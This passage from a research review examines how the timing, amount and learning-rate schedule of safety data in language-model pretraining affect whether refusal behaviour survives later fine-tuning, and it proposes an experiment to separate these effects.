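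They also looked for the effect in a public model, OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 Tülu-3 examples. It forgot less of the examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot these familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging evidence at a larger scale, but it is only a correlation. The model may have forgotten familiar examples less because they use common language that chemistry text keeps reinforcing.

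Using dropout in post-training, which randomly switches off parts of the network, also improved retention at both model sizes, so a developer who can't repeat pretraining could still try it. Mixing 1% ordinary web text into the post-training data helped the small models but had little effect on retention of the post-trained skill at one billion parameters.

### Why early exposure might help

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network, in which each feature has a strength $w=uv$, the product of one weight from each layer. Some features matter to every task, but the network needs different strengths for post-training and for the other stages. Others matter only to the post-training task. For a feature of the second kind, let $\beta$ be the strength that post-training needs and $c$ how strongly the current data activates the feature. Training then moves the two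 weights at the rates

$$\dot u = c\,(\beta-uv)\,v, \qquad \dot v = c\,(\beta-uv)\,u$$

If $u$ and $v$ are both zero, training can't change either, so a feature that is missing when post-training begins stays missing. Ordinary pretraining data doesn't activate the feature ($c=0$), so the network never learns it. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data comes from the post-training task, $c$ becomes roughly $\alpha$ and the feature can grow from tiny starting weights at a rate of about $\alpha\beta$. The later fine-tuning data doesn't activate the feature, so fine-tuning doesn't change it.

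A small example shows how this protects a skill. Suppose that post-training requires a shared feature at strength 2 and a specialized feature at strength 0.4, while later fine-tuning requires the shared feature at strength 1. Let the post-training loss be the sum of the squared errors, and suppose both networks stop training when the loss reaches 0.25.

| Network | Shared feature after post-training | Specialized feature | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
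|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exposure | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| No early exposure | 1.7 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.16 |

The network without early exposure has to change the shared feature more to reach the same loss, and fine-tuning then undoes that change.

The advantage in this example depends on stopping both networks at the same loss. If post-training continued until neither could improve, the network with early exposure would already be 0.16 ahead before fine-tuning, and both would then lose the same amount. In the real experiments, post-training continued until the models stopped improving, yet the advantage appeared only after fine-tuning. The theory therefore explains how separate features can protect a skill, but not why the benefit was absent before fine-tuning. Real networks can also learn new features during post-training, so late exposure may limit them less than it does in this example.

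The theory applies only partly to refusals. Recognizing a dangerous request may depend on features that fine-tuning on harmless data rarely uses, and early exposure could protect those features. But the model must also refuse once it recognizes the danger. Fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant always complies can directly weaken that step, so the model might still recognize the danger and answer anyway.

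### Separate circuits in toy models

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found more direct evidence that training order affects whether tasks share the same parts of a network. They trained two-layer transformers to infer from examples in the prompt whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a short string. In the imbalanced curriculum, 90% of the early training examples used one rule, and the mix gradually shifted to the even split that the balanced curriculum used throughout.

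All 100 networks with the imbalanced curriculum learned to apply both rules to new strings, compared with 22 of 100 with the balanced one. When Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks, those from the balanced curriculum also refused the other task much more often. The balanced networks were using one shared circuit for both tasks, so training them to refuse one affected the other. Disabling their second attention layer reduced accuracy to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last. In the imbalanced networks, disabling that layer reduced accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2% but left accuracy on copying the last at 99%.

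In a second experiment, closer to the question of early safety data, Bruijns and colleagues trained small models on artificial sentences that were supposed to obey rules, such as that anyone called Bob is a builder. The share of sentences that broke the rules rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining for some models and stayed at 40% for others, so both groups saw about the same total number of violations. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups almost always followed the rules when writing freely. But when a prompt was designed to trigger a particular rule, the models that had seen mostly correct sentences early in pretraining were less likely to break it.

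This comparison used nearly equal amounts of data and favours early learning, even though most of the later pretraining sentences broke the rules. But the final fine-tuning reinforced the rules, and Bruijns and colleagues did not test whether the rules survived further training on something else. They also caution that the effect may not appear in larger models, which learn many overlapping tasks. The result is a good reason to test early safety data in language models, though we cannot yet expect its effects to last longer than those of late data.

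### When safety text comes last

Lu and colleagues found that introducing safety data late worked much better than introducing it early. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from a checkpoint at 49 billion tokens, using 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of filtered web text, and varied which came first. All the models then went through the refusal training and preference training described earlier. The table shows by how many percentage points the preference training lowered the refusal rate.

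| Test of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

A model pretrained without safety text, ending on web text, lost 32 points, so safety text followed by web text gave no visible protection. About a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts also appear in the sources of the safety text, but the other two tests barely overlap with it and show the same pattern.

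"First" here means only 500 million tokens earlier, about 1% of the model's training. If that gap is enough to erase the effect, safety text from the first weeks of a long run should have little effect by the end unless it keeps appearing. This prediction agrees with the Hubble results and doesn't contradict Sam and colleagues, whose safety data continued to the end of pretraining. Feng and colleagues' models also saw the same kind of data again in post-training. So far, language models have benefited from safety data that starts before post-training and keeps appearing, and nobody has shown that safety data has a lasting effect if it appears only early.

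Whether the protection comes specifically from safety text is less certain. Lu and colleagues also tried other final datasets. Text about how AI systems should behave had no consistent effect, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, which consisted mostly of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. But models that ended on synthetic educational text refused about as often after preference training as those that ended on safety text, and the difference was not statistically significant. The protection may therefore come partly from the text's style or structure.

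The protection also faded in models with more pretraining. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusals at 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 at 504 billion and 0.5 at 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking share of safety text. In a separate test at 49 billion tokens, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. This fits their explanation, although the later checkpoints had also learned more in other ways. If the share is what matters, a final dose of 0.1% to 1% would be 15 billion to 150 billion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion, while the safety text in this experiment contained only 219 million distinct tokens.

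Other researchers add alignment text during mid-training, before post-training begins. *Model Spec Midtraining*, for example, uses synthetic documents about the values and behaviour developers want from a model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews this work and describes mixed evidence on whether the effects last. In one study, training on documents about a model's written principles improved behaviour in new situations, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason, and there was no clear improvement on realistic conversations or tasks.

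The evidence is also mixed on whether such text should start earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on positive discussion of AI were better aligned than ordinary models after identical post-training. The difference remained even though post-training included about 150,000 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning and 26,000 in preference training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which adds documents about compassion to an already pretrained Llama model, cites a finding by Tice and others that such data works somewhat less well near the end of training. It also notes that the last data a model sees could have more influence. Both effects could be real, since late data is more recent but the model may learn less from it when the learning rate is low.

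### Timing, amount and learning rate

Changing when safety data starts usually also changes how much of it the model sees and at what learning rate. Sam and colleagues used the schedule of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, for every run. Its developers describe it as a WSD schedule that lowers the rate to zero over the last tenth of training. The table, which leaves out warmup, shows what each start time means under that schedule and, for comparison, under cosine decay to zero.

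| Start of safety data | Tokens from then on | Average rate with WSD, % of peak | Average rate with cosine, % of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 95 | 50 |
| 20% | 480 billion | 94 | 38 |
| 60% | 240 billion | 88 | 12 |

If the runs followed this WSD schedule, the average learning rate on the safety data hardly differed between them. The difference in the amount of data is a more serious problem, because the 0% model had two and a half times as much training with safety data as the 60% model. With cosine decay, both problems would have been large. The best start time in these experiments may therefore not be the best one under a different schedule.

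Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of safety data also differed, and reply that models with more of it were not always safer. This rules out the simplest explanation, that more is always better, but an ideal amount somewhere in the middle would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect.

Feng and colleagues' fixed-budget experiment controls for the amount of data but not for the learning rate. In their one-billion-parameter models, the rate fell from $5\times10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ during pretraining, averaging about $2.75\times10^{-4}$. The highest post-training rate they tried at that size was $2\times10^{-4}$. Data in pretraining would therefore usually have produced larger updates, and it was also surrounded by more varied text. Some of the post-training schedules are also unclear, because two of the five peak rates are below the listed decay floor of $5\times10^{-5}$.

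Lu and colleagues' comparison of the two orders comes closest to isolating timing. Both models saw the same text, and if the listed learning rate of $7.45\times10^{-5}$ applied to both halves, they learned from the safety text at the same rate. The experiments also give a small hint about the effect of lowering the rate. The original OLMo 2 run was probably still near its peak rate of about $4\times10^{-4}$ at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, so continuing at $7.45\times10^{-5}$ cut the rate sharply. During preference training, refusals fell by 32 points in models that had continued on web text at this lower rate and by 38 points in models that had skipped the extra pretraining. If a lower rate makes refusals more fragile, the effect was too small to outweigh whatever the extra text contributed.

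None of these studies varied the pretraining schedule independently of the data. The better placement for safety data, as for mathematics data, could easily depend on the schedule.

### An experiment that would separate them

A grid of experiments that vary both data timing and learning rate schedule could separate the three effects. Suppose every model trains on 600 billion tokens, 6 billion of which are safety text. Researchers would concentrate that text in one tenth of the run or spread it evenly throughout, and repeat each placement under three schedules. Each cell shows the average learning rate on the safety text as a percentage of the peak.

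| Schedule | At 10–20% of training | At 50–60% | At 90–100% | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WSD, last tenth decays to zero | 100 | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Linear decay to zero | 85 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

In the constant row, the amount of safety data and the learning rate are the same in every column, so any difference comes from timing. If early learning builds more durable behaviour, the first column should show the most refusals retained after later fine-tuning. If recent data matters most, as Lu and colleagues' results suggest, the third column should.

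Comparing the constant and WSD schedules in the first two columns also tests whether decay makes a behaviour fragile. These models learn the safety text in the same way and differ only in the last tenth of the run, so if the WSD models lose more refusals afterwards, the cause must be the decay. Each schedule also needs a control model trained without safety text, because the schedule could affect how well the model later learns refusals.

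To test the effect of the learning rate alone, researchers could put the safety text in separate batches halfway through a constant-rate run and lower the rate only for those batches. The timing, the amount of safety text and the end of training would stay the same. Repeating some cells with three times as much safety text would show whether more data can make up for a lower rate. Under linear decay, the total learning rate applied to the safety text is 17 times larger in the first column than in the third, so tripling the data might not be enough.

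After pretraining, every model would get the same supervised fine-tuning, including training on refusals. Each model would then go through the fair test of durability described earlier, with benign fine-tuning at several learning rates.

Including controls, the grid's 15 models need only about as much computing as 7.5 complete runs, because many share their early stages. The constant and WSD models are identical until the last tenth of training, and models with late safety text can branch from the control. Each of Sam and colleagues' runs took roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, close to the scale of Lu and colleagues' main experiments, should need about a twentieth of that. Five repetitions of the whole grid at this size would take about as much computing as two of Sam and colleagues' runs, before fine-tuning and testing. The most promising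 cells would then need repeating in much longer runs, since the protection that Lu and colleagues found had almost vanished at 4 trillion tokens.
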